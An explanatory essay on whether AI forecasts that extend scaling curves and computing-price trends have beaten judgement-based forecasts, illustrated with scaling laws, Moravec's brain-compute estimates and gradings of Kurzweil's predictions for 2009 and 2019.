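# Have forecasts based on scaling curves predicted AI better than intuition?

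## Two ways to forecast AI, and how to compare them

Since the 1950s, computer scientists have published forecasts of what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do and when. Governments, companies and funders now plan around them. Some forecasters extend a measured trend, such as the falling price of computing power. Others name a date based on their own sense of the field. The two methods can be compared using about fifty years of cases, from the roboticist Hans Moravec's essays of the 1970s to the forecasts of 2026.

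A scaling-curve forecast extends a measured trend, in an input or in performance, to predict a future value or date. A judgement-based forecast comes from a person's overall sense of the matter, without a stated trend that determines the answer. The research organisation Epoch AI made a similar distinction in January 2023, when it reviewed forecasts of transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that would speed up world economic growth tenfold. It separated quantitative models, such as the researcher Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" with a median date of 2052, from the judgement of expert forecasting teams.

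Most real forecasts mix the two. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, give the example of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who places a measured trend in computer chips within a much broader theory of evolution and technology, and supports that theory mainly with his own authority. They point out that even a forecaster who starts from computer speed needs to judge why speed matters and other factors do not.

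### The four links of a curve-based forecast

A forecaster who goes from a curve to a date for some capability needs four things:

1. an input trend, that is, a quantity that has grown at a steady rate and that the forecaster expects to go on growing;
2. a capability link, which connects the amount of the input to what a system can do;
3. a threshold, the level that counts as success;
4. a date, which follows by arithmetic from the other three.

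The input is usually compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step. Steady growth here means that the quantity multiplies by the same factor every year, and forecasters often express it as a doubling time. This link has the best data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation report, estimates that training compute for leading models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. Language models drafted the report and researchers checked it.

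Researchers have measured part of the capability link. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, its training data or its compute. Loss is a language model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, so lower is better. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives a common form:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is compute, $L_\infty$ is a floor that more compute cannot remove, and researchers fit $A$ and $\alpha$ to a series of smaller training runs. A small error in $\alpha$ matters more the further the curve is extended. For example, if the fitted $\alpha$ is 0.05 (an invented value), the curve predicts that ten times the compute cuts the loss above the floor by 11%, and a thousand times the compute cuts it by 29%. If the true value is 0.06, the cuts are 13% and 34%, so the error grows from about 2 percentage points to about 5.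 Uncertainty about the floor makes the forecast less certain still. A change in training method or data can also alter the curve.

Loss also differs from capability, which researchers usually measure with a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a score. Sarma and colleagues say it is unclear how such measures relate to general intelligence. Benchmark scores also have a ceiling. Many leading models now score in the high 80s out of 100 on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, so their scores barely distinguish them.

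As methods improve, reaching a given level of performance takes less compute. This is called algorithmic progress. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the gain from that progress. If compute quadruples each year while the compute needed for a given result halves, effective compute grows eightfold a year.

Forecasters can also skip the input and extend performance directly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a common capability scale and extends the trend of the best ones to about 4.4 units by October 2028. The same method, run from September 2024, would have slightly underestimated what followed. This supports the method, though the test covers little more than a year. The method ignores what drives the trend, so a slowdown in compute or a speed-up from AI-assisted research would make its forecasts inaccurate. Someone must also judge what a system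 at 4.4 units can do in the world.

Forecasters usually rely on guesswork when they choose the threshold. To predict a date for human-level AI, they have often used the computing capacity of the human brain, but estimates of that capacity differ by orders of magnitude depending on what one counts. Armstrong and Sotala describe many such predictions as "Moore's law hence AI", after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People forecast accumulated work fairly well but new insights badly. These predictions treat AI as a matter of accumulated work, so they hold only if it needs no new insight, and many of the predictors offered no argument on that point.

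Sarma and colleagues grade the evidence in much the same order, rating compute trends as a highly robust signal, the continuation of scaling laws as a medium one, and specific dates as a weak one. The grades describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurate it is.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the largest training run at the start of 2030 uses $10^{25}$ FLOP, and that this figure quadruples every year, a doubling time of six months. A forecaster believes that some capability requires $10^{28}$ FLOP. On an ordinary graph the growth bends upwards ever more steeply. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by ten, it is a straight line. The line has three steps to climb and climbs 0.6 of a step a year, so it arrives after five years, at the start of 2035. In general the wait is

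$$t = \frac{\log(T/C_0)}{\log g}$$

where $T$ is the threshold, $C_0$ the present value and $g$ the yearly growth factor. The table gives the wait in years for other choices.

| Yearly growth | Threshold $10^{28}$ FLOP | Threshold $10^{31}$ FLOP | Threshold $10^{34}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| twofold | 10.0 | 19.9 | 29.9 |
| fourfold | 5.0 | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| eightfold | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10.0 |

At fourfold annual growth, an error of a factor of a thousand in the threshold moves the date by only five years. The method's strength is that, when growth is fast, it can tolerate large uncertainty about the threshold. An error in the growth rate stretches or shrinks the whole wait. If compute doubles each year instead of quadrupling, every wait in the fourfold row becomes twice as long, and the most distant dates move furthest. Two forecasters who start from the same point and draw equally straight lines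 can therefore arrive at 2033 and 2059. Past data may help them settle the growth rate, but they may have only judgement to go on when choosing the threshold.

### The record of unaided judgement

The usual evidence against judgement is the optimism that followed the 1956 Dartmouth conference, the summer meeting regarded as the start of AI as a field. In a 1957 talk, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No program beat a reigning champion in a match until 1997. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take about twenty years. In 1962 he changed his guess to 1978, and by 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially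 solved" within a generation.

Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed these forecasts in 2016 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, agrees that AI hype peaked from 1956 to 1973. But he went back to the original texts and found that forecasters were not constantly overoptimistic. Simon made the much-quoted claim in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep the advantage in several kinds of job. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article has enough plain errors, such as giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald", to make his denial believable.

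Other prominent researchers were sceptical. At a panel in 1961 John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, told two of the leading optimists that they had not convinced him. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought that pattern recognition and translation might need a different kind of computer. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected adult human-level machines within twenty years, and they were wrong. Another 32% said twenty to fifty years, and 42% said more than fifty. By the mid-1970s most researchers had grown cautious, and Muehlhauser concludes that the next wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was mainly about commercial "expert systems" for narrow tasks.

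The best-known attempt to treat such predictions as data is the 2012 study by Armstrong and Sotala. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected 257 predictions from 1950 onwards, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint when a predictor gave a range. Predictions often differed by fifty years. About a third of the dates, 34 of 95, were 16 to 25 years after the prediction, which Armstrong and Sotala took as weak evidence for the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. They found little support for the popular belief that predictors expect AI to arrive at the end of their own lives, since only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

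The study's most quoted result, that experts and non-experts gave indistinguishable dates, comes from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data contain no column for expertise. The 62 "experts" and 33 "non-experts" match a column that recorded whether a prediction's method relied on "expert authority". That term apparently meant an expert's unexplained intuition or a lay person's trust in experts. Moravec and Kurzweil each appear in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that the finding was an error, but Sarma and colleagues quoted it in 2026 without the correction.

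Predictions do differ by the predictor's occupation. In a re-analysis by Armstrong that Grace published, 54% of predictions by researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI of broadly human ability) placed AI 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people outside AI and futurism. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates and doubtful entries, leaving 65 predictions. Among those from 2000 onwards, the median was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. With 13 people in one group and 16 in the other, the size of the gap is uncertain. AI Impacts also found that surveys tend to produce dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people, so a collection of public statements probably overstates how soon the field as a whole expected AI.

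The mistaken comparison incidentally offers some evidence about the value of curves. Predictions that relied on the forecaster's authority, without explanation, looked much like the rest, many of which came with models or arguments. Grace remarks that Kurzweil gives nearly the same date whether or not he mentions hardware trends. Perhaps some forecasters used a curve to support a date they had already chosen, but the categories are too muddled to support more than a suspicion.

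Armstrong and Sotala also compared the whole set with 15 predictions that had already failed, saw the same pattern in both, and inferred that recent predictions probably shared the old faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* argues that failures are a biased sample. A prediction made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 if it said "ten years", but not if it said "fifty years". Short predictions will therefore always be overrepresented among the failures, whatever the quality of the rest. However, the six predictions from before 1980 in the cleaned data were unusually optimistic.

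So we can't calculate a success rate for judgement from this record, but the predicted dates are so far apart that most of them must be wrong. This fits what psychologists know about expertise, which develops where people get quick feedback on their guesses. Forecasters of human-level AI got almost none. Armstrong and Sotala add that where experts do badly, simple models often do better, even models built from the experts' own criteria. That gives some reason to expect curves to help, but the evidence comes from fields where outcomes arrive often enough to check the forecasts.

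### What a fair comparison needs

We can show that a forecast based on a curve was more accurate than one based on judgement only if both were made on the same date about the same question, both gave probabilities that can be scored, and the outcome is now known.

The wording of the question can affect a forecast more than the method does. A 2023 survey of AI researchers, cited by Sarma and colleagues, gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The date of the forecast also matters, because later forecasters know more. A similar survey a year earlier had put the first of these dates at 2060.

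Scoring requires probabilities because a date alone doesn't show how sure the forecaster was. A common rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while one who said 60% scores 0.16 or 0.36, so confidence improves the score only when the forecast is right. A single question is weak evidence of who forecasts better, because the worse forecaster may have been lucky.

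Old forecasts rarely meet these conditions. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, published by Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to score forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead and concluded that one could learn little of value from them. Many were too vague to judge. For example, a 1964 forecast said that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it gave no standard of reliability. Others were precise, but the information needed to check them was hard to find. Forecasters seldom gave their confidence as a number, and most forecasts had no simple baseline for comparison.

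Curve-based and intuitive forecasts of AI are hard to compare because they often answer different questions. Forecasters who use curves tend to predict what the curves measure, such as FLOP or loss, while others talk about human-level intelligence. A correct forecast of compute doesn't show that the same method can predict capability. Some forecasts also affect the outcome they predict, as when the chip industry adopted Moore's law as a target and worked to meet it. The forecasting tournaments of the 2020s come closest to a fair test, but they cover a few years at most, and skill at precise, short-term questions may not carry over to vague, long-term ones.

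Muehlhauser reports that the collection behind these studies contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three projected when growing computer power would reach an estimate of the brain's capacity, so the collection has no individual predictions based on intuition from those years to compare them with.

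## Moravec's forecasts from the price of computing power, 1974 to 1998

Hans Moravec started forecasting AI because his robots were slow. His early machines stopped for up to 15 minutes after every metre to process their camera images, according to Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028, pero nadie* (2026), a Spanish-language report on a profile of Moravec in *New York* magazine. He concluded that AI needed computing power more than new ideas. Over about 25 years, he made several estimates of how much computation the human brain does and used the falling price of computers to forecast when a machine could match it.

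### How the forecast changed

*Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes each version of the forecast. Moravec first compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits and estimated that the brain performs roughly a trillion operations per second. The computers AI researchers then used performed about a million. When he wrote this up in 1974, the price of a transistor had fallen a hundredfold every decade, from $100 in 1950 to one cent in 1970, and Intel was selling a computer on a chip. He thought engineers might connect a million of these chips, and that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could do this in about ten years for a few billion dollars.

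Nobody started such a project. By the end of the 1970s Moravec was predicting a sufficiently powerful supercomputer in about twenty years, if people put in as much effort as the weapons laboratories did. By the mid-1980s that much effort seemed unlikely too, so in his book *Mind Children* (1988) he asked when the power would become cheap. He also began to estimate the brain's computation from the retina, which raised the figure tenfold. In the late 1990s, for his second book, *Robot*, he changed how he scaled up from the retina, which raised the estimate tenfold again.

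| Version | Brain's operations per second | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | Apollo-scale project, a few billion dollars | about 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | supercomputer, with weapons-laboratory effort | about 2000 |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10¹³ | $10,000 computer | about 2020 or 2030 |
| *Robot*, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 personal computer | about 2030 |

Between the last two rows, the amount of computation that a dollar had to buy rose a hundredfold, but the forecast date hardly moved. Moravec's new data from the 1990s showed computing prices falling faster than before, which roughly offset the higher requirement. The stable date makes the method look more precise than it was.

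### The 1998 estimate step by step

Moravec (1998) sets out the calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He measures speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
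2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 100 million MIPS.

In operations per second, this is

$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 \times 10^5 = 10^{14}$$

The first two steps rest on measurements and working programs. The third assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computation per unit of volume as the retina, and critics challenged it at once. The journal printed their comments in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, which begins with Hanson (1998). Another contributor, Anders Sandberg, objected that the retina is a highly optimised, flat piece of tissue and may not be typical. His own estimate, based on the signals that pass between groups of neurons in the cortex,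 was 10¹⁶ operations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. But scaling up from the retina by the neuron counts Sandberg cited, rather than by volume, lowers Moravec's figure to between 10¹² and 10¹³.

Moravec replied that volume is the better guide, because evolution can as easily produce two small neurons as one twice the size. He accepted that the retina might do more or less computation per unit of volume than the rest of the brain, so his estimate could be too high or too low. He also checked the estimate against the brain's memory capacity. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have usually had about one megabyte for each MIPS, so this implies about 100 million MIPS, which agrees with his estimate, though the figure of one byte per synapse is another guess.

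To get a date, Moravec plotted how much computing power $1,000 had bought since 1900. The amount doubled about every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year by the late 1990s. Personal computers had reached roughly 100 MIPS by 1997, so they needed to become a million times faster, or about 20 doublings. They would reach that speed in 2017 at one doubling a year, in 2027 at one every 18 months, and in 2037 at one every two years, and Moravec forecast the 2020s. He knew that chip engineers were predicting an end to the trend, but they had also done so in the mid-1970s, and progress had then sped up.

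Moravec's choice of $1,000 was a judgement. He wrote that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the brain's computing power and that their successors would pass it within a decade. But he didn't expect anyone to use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available. He argued that a machine with human-like performance would make economic sense only when its computer cost about $1,000. That assumption made his forecast date more than a decade later. David Villa, another commentator, thought such a machine would be worth the money, if only to prove that human-level AI is possible. Moravec answered that it would take hundreds of millions of dollars and that too few people saw any need for it.

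### From computing power to ability

A forecast of when the hardware will arrive is also a forecast of AI only if AI's abilities improve with computing power. Moravec's evidence that they do came mainly from robot vision. A computer of 1 MIPS could track a white line, one of 10 MIPS could follow complex grey patches, and one of 100 MIPS could follow a road. Programs that read text had improved in a similar way.

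Computers had become far cheaper since 1960, yet AI had advanced slowly, which was an obvious difficulty for the forecasts. In *Power and Presence*, a chapter of *Robot*, Moravec (1998) argues that researchers were spending less on each machine. In the mid-1960s they used machines that cost $10 million, and by the late 1980s they had $10,000 workstations. Budgets per machine fell as fast as prices, so the typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS for thirty years. Once the power began to rise in the 1990s, machines started to recognise speech and drive across the country. If this explanation is right, it also exposes a weakness in the forecast, because a forecaster with a price curve still has to guess how much people will spend on computers.

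Computer chess avoided the stall because large companies supplied powerful machines. The best programs rose from a rating of 800 in 1956, a very weak beginner's level, to over 2700 in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Over the same period, the number of move sequences a program could examine grew ten-million-fold, so ratings rose by an average of about 270 points for each tenfold increase. Moravec also credited a few good ideas and large stores of openings and endings, so the curve doesn't isolate the effect of speed.

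Moravec then used Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Its specialized chips processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would, which was about one thirtieth of his estimate for a human. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, so he took the near-equal match as support for the estimate. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If Deep Blue had needed only a tenth of the power, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would have seemed just as plausible. The check could have clearly failed only if matching Kasparov had required more power than Moravec assigned to the entire brain.

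### The dispute over 2010

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, reads *Mind Children* as a failed forecast. In a dialogue from MIRI (2021), an imaginary Moravec predicts "strong AI" around 2010. Yudkowsky accepts that the hardware forecast was good, but objects that nobody knew how much computing power a mind requires. He makes the same objection to all forecasts that start from the brain.

Defenders of Moravec answer by quoting the book. He wrote that if prices kept falling at the same rate, a supercomputer costing $10 million would have enough power to match a human before 2010, and a personal computer costing $1,000 would have it by 2030. Both dates are for hardware. They imply a tenfold fall in price every five years, so a $10,000 machine would arrive in about 2025, which is consistent with Moravec's recollection in 2004.

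Page 68 of the book includes the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028. Some readers take this as a date for machines with human intelligence, others as a date for a cheap computer with the necessary power. Moravec also describes the robot of "half a century" ahead, about 2038, as far better than people at reasoning and roughly their equal in perception and movement. So 2010 is a poor summary of the book, because it was when Moravec expected one very expensive machine to be fast enough, and he gave economic reasons for expecting AI to arrive later.

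His later statements also give different dates. In *Superhumanism*, a magazine profile, Platt (1995) reported that Moravec expected universal robots by 2010, conscious machines by 2030 and human-level intelligence by 2040. In the discussion of 1998, Moravec said he was working patiently "towards AI around 2020", and he expected robots with the perception and movement of a lizard by 2010. Anyone crediting or faulting Moravec can therefore choose among 2020, 2028, 2038 and 2040, and he attached no probabilities to any of them.

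### Missing theory or missing power

Moravec's doctoral supervisor, John McCarthy, was a founder of the field and held the opposite view. As Moravec tells it, McCarthy wrote in many essays that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. This was the orthodox position, and it made Moravec's figure of a trillion operations per second look very pessimistic. In this account McCarthy gave no date, so we can't compare the accuracy of his view with that of the curve.

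The economist Robin Hanson argued in 1998 that Moravec's examples came from the fields most likely to support him. Moravec had shown that progress followed computer speed in chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. But many AI researchers had avoided these fields precisely because they thought speed was the obstacle there. They had chosen problems where programs seemed to lack knowledge, and they blamed their slow progress on the amount of knowledge that someone would have to put in. If they were right, faster machines would not help them much.

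Hanson also asked whose computer determined the pace of AI progress. If it was the typical researcher's, then a funder could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. Moravec replied that AI researchers had never had the money for a serious supercomputer. Some laboratories had received Connection Machines, computers with thousands of small processors, but he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of one for his robot program, while his desktop workstation ran at 20. Later he built a small model in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations reach human-level AI in year 20, while ten researchers sharing the same budget have enough computing power by year 14. He doubted that ten people could get through the necessary trial and error, and Hanson pointed out that the model left out the number of trials needed and the cost of each.

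Moravec said that the field's founders had made a "giant mistake" in copying only the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most human skill is unconscious and needs both enormous computing power and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson noted that this partly conceded his objection, and asked whether progress in gathering that knowledge would also follow progress in hardware. Moravec agreed that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vast computers, but said that computing power was the limit "under current circumstances". Wlodzislaw Duch, another commentator, recalled that Japan's fifth-generation computer project had also stressed speed, with little result.

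Hanson was right that the examples were selective, and Moravec never supplied the missing evidence. Later developments favoured Moravec on the larger question, though not in a way either of them described. Large language models acquire their knowledge from data during training, so more computing power also lets a program learn more, and the distinction between fields limited by speed and fields limited by knowledge is now less clear. Moravec came close to this idea in one passage of his article, where he expected factories to train robot programs on large data sets, perhaps with computers 1,000 times as powerful as the robot's own, and then copy the results into each machine.

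### What happened to the hardware

In the late 1970s, Moravec forecast that a supercomputer would perform a trillion operations per second by about 2000. He was roughly correct about computing speed. In his 1998 article, he put the largest experimental machines at a few million MIPS, or a few trillion instructions per second.

*Mind Children* did better still. Moravec reports that in 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured more than 10 trillion operations per second. The book had predicted that a $10 million machine would reach this speed "before 2010", so the prediction came true several years early and for less money. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, a list of interview questions that he drafted with language models, the writer Gwern (2026) also calls the book's forecast for cheap machines "remarkably accurate".

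Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, went on sale in October 2022 for $1,599, eight years before the 2030 deadline. Its peak speed is about 83 trillion floating-point operations per second, which is eight times Moravec's 1988 target and a little below his 1998 target of 100 trillion. At the same ratio of price to speed, 100 trillion would have cost about $1,900, not including the rest of the computer. General inflation since 1998 accounts for much of the difference between that and $1,000.

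Moravec's MIPS measured how fast a computer runs ordinary programs, but a graphics card reaches its peak speed only when it does the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. He made this distinction for Deep Blue, whose general-purpose part ran at only a thousand MIPS. An ordinary desktop processor still falls far short of 100 million MIPS. The hardware forecast was therefore right for the kind of chip that AI came to use, which is not quite the kind he had plotted. In the 1998 discussion, Dan Clemmensen suggested that the cheap machine might contain specialised chips. Moravec agreed that such chips were useful for some purposes but thought their advantage might be short-lived.

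### What happened to the capability

The capability forecast is harder to judge because most of its dates, from 2028 to 2040, have not arrived. "AI around 2020" was wrong if it meant human-level AI.

Dan Kagan-Kans, who wrote the *New York* profile in July 2026, concluded that Moravec's prediction of human-level AI in 2028 had ended up on target. Infobae reports that he nonetheless called the method crude. Moravec's figure for the brain was doubtful, and computing power grew unevenly after 1988. Kagan-Kans still thought the emphasis on computing power was brilliant. Moravec told him that things were more or less on track and would not take much longer. Because 2028 is still two years away, Kagan-Kans's conclusion is a judgement about where AI is heading and cannot yet be confirmed.

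Moravec was wrong about which method would succeed. He had expected advanced AI to consist of modules that people designed by hand for particular abilities. He admits the mistake in the interview, according to Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026), a Chinese account of it. In the 1980s Geoffrey Hinton was studying neural networks a few metres from Moravec's office at Carnegie Mellon University, and Moravec considered them a dead end. In 1998 he expected learning to matter more and more, but he still thought that more specialised designs were much better than neural networks for robots. This partly supports McCarthy's side, since the field did need a method that its leading forecaster had rejected.

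AI abilities also developed in a different order than Moravec had planned. He wanted robots to go through stages resembling the evolution of vertebrates, with movement and perception as the foundation for reasoning, but language models learned to write text and computer code without a body. Robots can now do backflips and run a half marathon faster than a person, but they are not close to human dexterity, the roboticist Ken Goldberg said in Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*. This matters for the 2040 forecast because Moravec said in 1995 that by then "there will be no job people can do better than robots", in a quotation collected by Elon University. At a recent robotics conference in China, most of an audience of thousands voted against the claim that humanoid robots would replace most human workers by 2050.

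One question in a revised list that a language model suggested to Gwern is which part of the forecast was right by accident. One candidate is Moravec's assumption that AI would have to wait until computers with the power of a brain were cheap. Companies paid for expensive ones once they expected a return. Another is his estimate of the brain's computing power, which covers the speed needed to run a mind but not the computation needed to train one. Errors like these can offset each other and still produce a reasonable date.

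The curve of computing prices led Moravec to anticipate the importance of computing power when most of his field dismissed it. It helped him less in predicting when human-level machines would arrive. The computer scientists in the 1972 survey who expected such machines only after 2022 did not use a curve, and so far their forecasts have done as well as his.

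## Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Ray Kurzweil, who invented early reading machines for the blind and developed speech-recognition systems, relied on the same falling price of computing power as Moravec but predicted far more from it. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) makes hundreds of predictions about computers, schools, medicine, war and the arts in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Few other AI forecasters have made so many predictions for specific years. Several people have graded the ones for 2009 and 2019.

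### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil calls his central idea the law of accelerating returns. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) claims that the basic measures of any information technology, such as speed per dollar, grow exponentially, even through wars and recessions, because engineers use each generation of technology to build the next. A single technology follows an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. As growth slows, researchers look for a replacement. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and integrated circuits followed. Kurzweil treats Moore's law as the fifth stage of a trend that began with the machines that processed the 1890 US census.

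He also claims that the growth speeds up. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he reports that computer speed per unit of cost doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, then every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He calls this doubly exponential growth because the doubling time keeps shrinking. Over a decade, a quantity that doubles every year grows about 1,000-fold, while one that doubles every eight months grows about 33,000-fold.

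The engineer Dan Luu, who reviewed the records of well-known futurists in 2022, thinks the acceleration comes largely from how Kurzweil fitted his curve. Kurzweil combined data points for silicon chips with one much older point, which made the fitted line bend upwards. Luu recalls that chip engineers at the time widely expected the fast growth to end soon. Moravec found a similar acceleration in his own price data, so it was not purely a result of the fitting, but Kurzweil was wrong to expect it to continue.

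Kurzweil was also careless with some of the trends he extended. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year annually. Luu puts the actual rise at 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and the worldwide figure mostly reflected a drop in unusually early deaths.

### From the curve to 2029 and 2045

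To get dates for AI, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's last figure. He expected supercomputers to reach this speed by 2009 and cheap computers by about 2019. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he says that many observers accept the hardware forecast, but that whether the software will exist is more controversial. He expected researchers to get the software by reverse engineering the brain. He predicted a machine that could pass as human by 2029, ten years after the cheap hardware, but no curve determines that gap.

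The date of 2045 for the "Singularity", when he expects people to merge with vastly more intelligent machines, comes from his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second. The world spends 10¹² dollars a year on computation by then, which buys

$$\frac{10^{12}}{10^{3}} \times 10^{17} = 10^{26}$$

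calculations per second, Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone buys 10²⁶, so a year's spending buys a billion times the capacity of humanity. The curve doesn't explain why the threshold should be a billion. If Kurzweil had chosen equality with humanity, the same curve would have given a date in the early 2030s.

Kurzweil has kept 2029 as his date for human-level AI. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his repeated claim that by then an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". In 2002, he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. To pass, a machine has to convince human judges in conversation that it is a person.

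### How people graded the predictions

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) organised the most careful grading of the predictions for 2009. He split them into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each one as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. Nine of the 18 people who offered to help did so. Each worked through the statements in a different random order, so they couldn't pick the ones they had strong opinions about. They made 531 assessments, from 10 to 172 per person.

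*Assessing Kurzweil* allowed two extra years, so predictions for 2009 had until the end of 2011 to come true. Assessors were told to consider whether someone in 1999 could have profited from believing each prediction. They were told not to give ambiguous wording the benefit of the doubt, but an obvious prediction counted as much as a bold one. A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, had nearly the same instructions but chose which predictions to grade, so its results are less reliable.

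Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 statements about 2019. Thirty-four volunteers made 3,078 assessments, and 24 of them graded every statement. The volunteers judged the statements against conditions in 2019, not during the pandemic. More than half of their assessments were a plain "false".

Kurzweil graded his predictions for 2009 twice. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), he wrote in January 2010 that 89 of 108 were entirely correct and 13 more were "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. By October he counted 147 predictions, of which 115 were entirely correct and 12 essentially correct.

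| Grading | Statements | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil on 2009, January 2010 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil on 2009, October 2010 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers on 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers on 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers on 2019 | 105 | about 24% | about 65% |

"Right" includes the weakly true and essentially correct statements, and "wrong" includes the weakly false ones. The rest were undecidable or, in Kurzweil's own gradings, partially correct.

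### Why the scores differ

The graders disagreed about what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two statements, and one assessor marked the first false and the second true, so the passage earned half the available credit even though its bold prediction failed. Armstrong had earlier graded ten passages himself and found five at least weakly true. A reader who graded the same ten, but required every part of a passage to be right, scored Kurzweil at only 10 to 20%. The two agreed about most of the facts and differed mainly in their grading rule.

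Splitting a prediction also creates statements that turn out right or wrong together. A forecaster who expects faster chips can say so once, or say it separately for laptops, phones and supercomputers. The percentage judged correct then depends partly on how often the forecaster repeats the same idea.

Vague words such as "common" and "most" caused further disagreement. Kurzweil had predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he marked this correct by counting music players and cameras as computers. He also marked correct his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used" in 2009, but IEEE Spectrum cites a 2008 market survey that forecast such chips would have only about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest by 2015. Kurzweil stood by his prediction that eyeglass displays would project images into users' eyes, arguing that some such displays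 existed and that he had not said they would be common.

Kurzweil had an interest in a high score. The volunteers had less at stake, but they knew whose predictions they were grading, and some may not have known about products that already existed. The New Atlantis reported that the journalist Alex Knapp also found most of the 2009 predictions wrong. One was that accelerating returns would keep the economy expanding, but the United States was in recession for the first half of 2009.

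### Kurzweil and other futurists

A score of 42% is hard to interpret because nobody asked a control group in 1999 to predict the same things. Armstrong thought it impressive, because many of the statements were specific, and he suspected that most people's 1999 predictions for 2019 would have been a lot worse.

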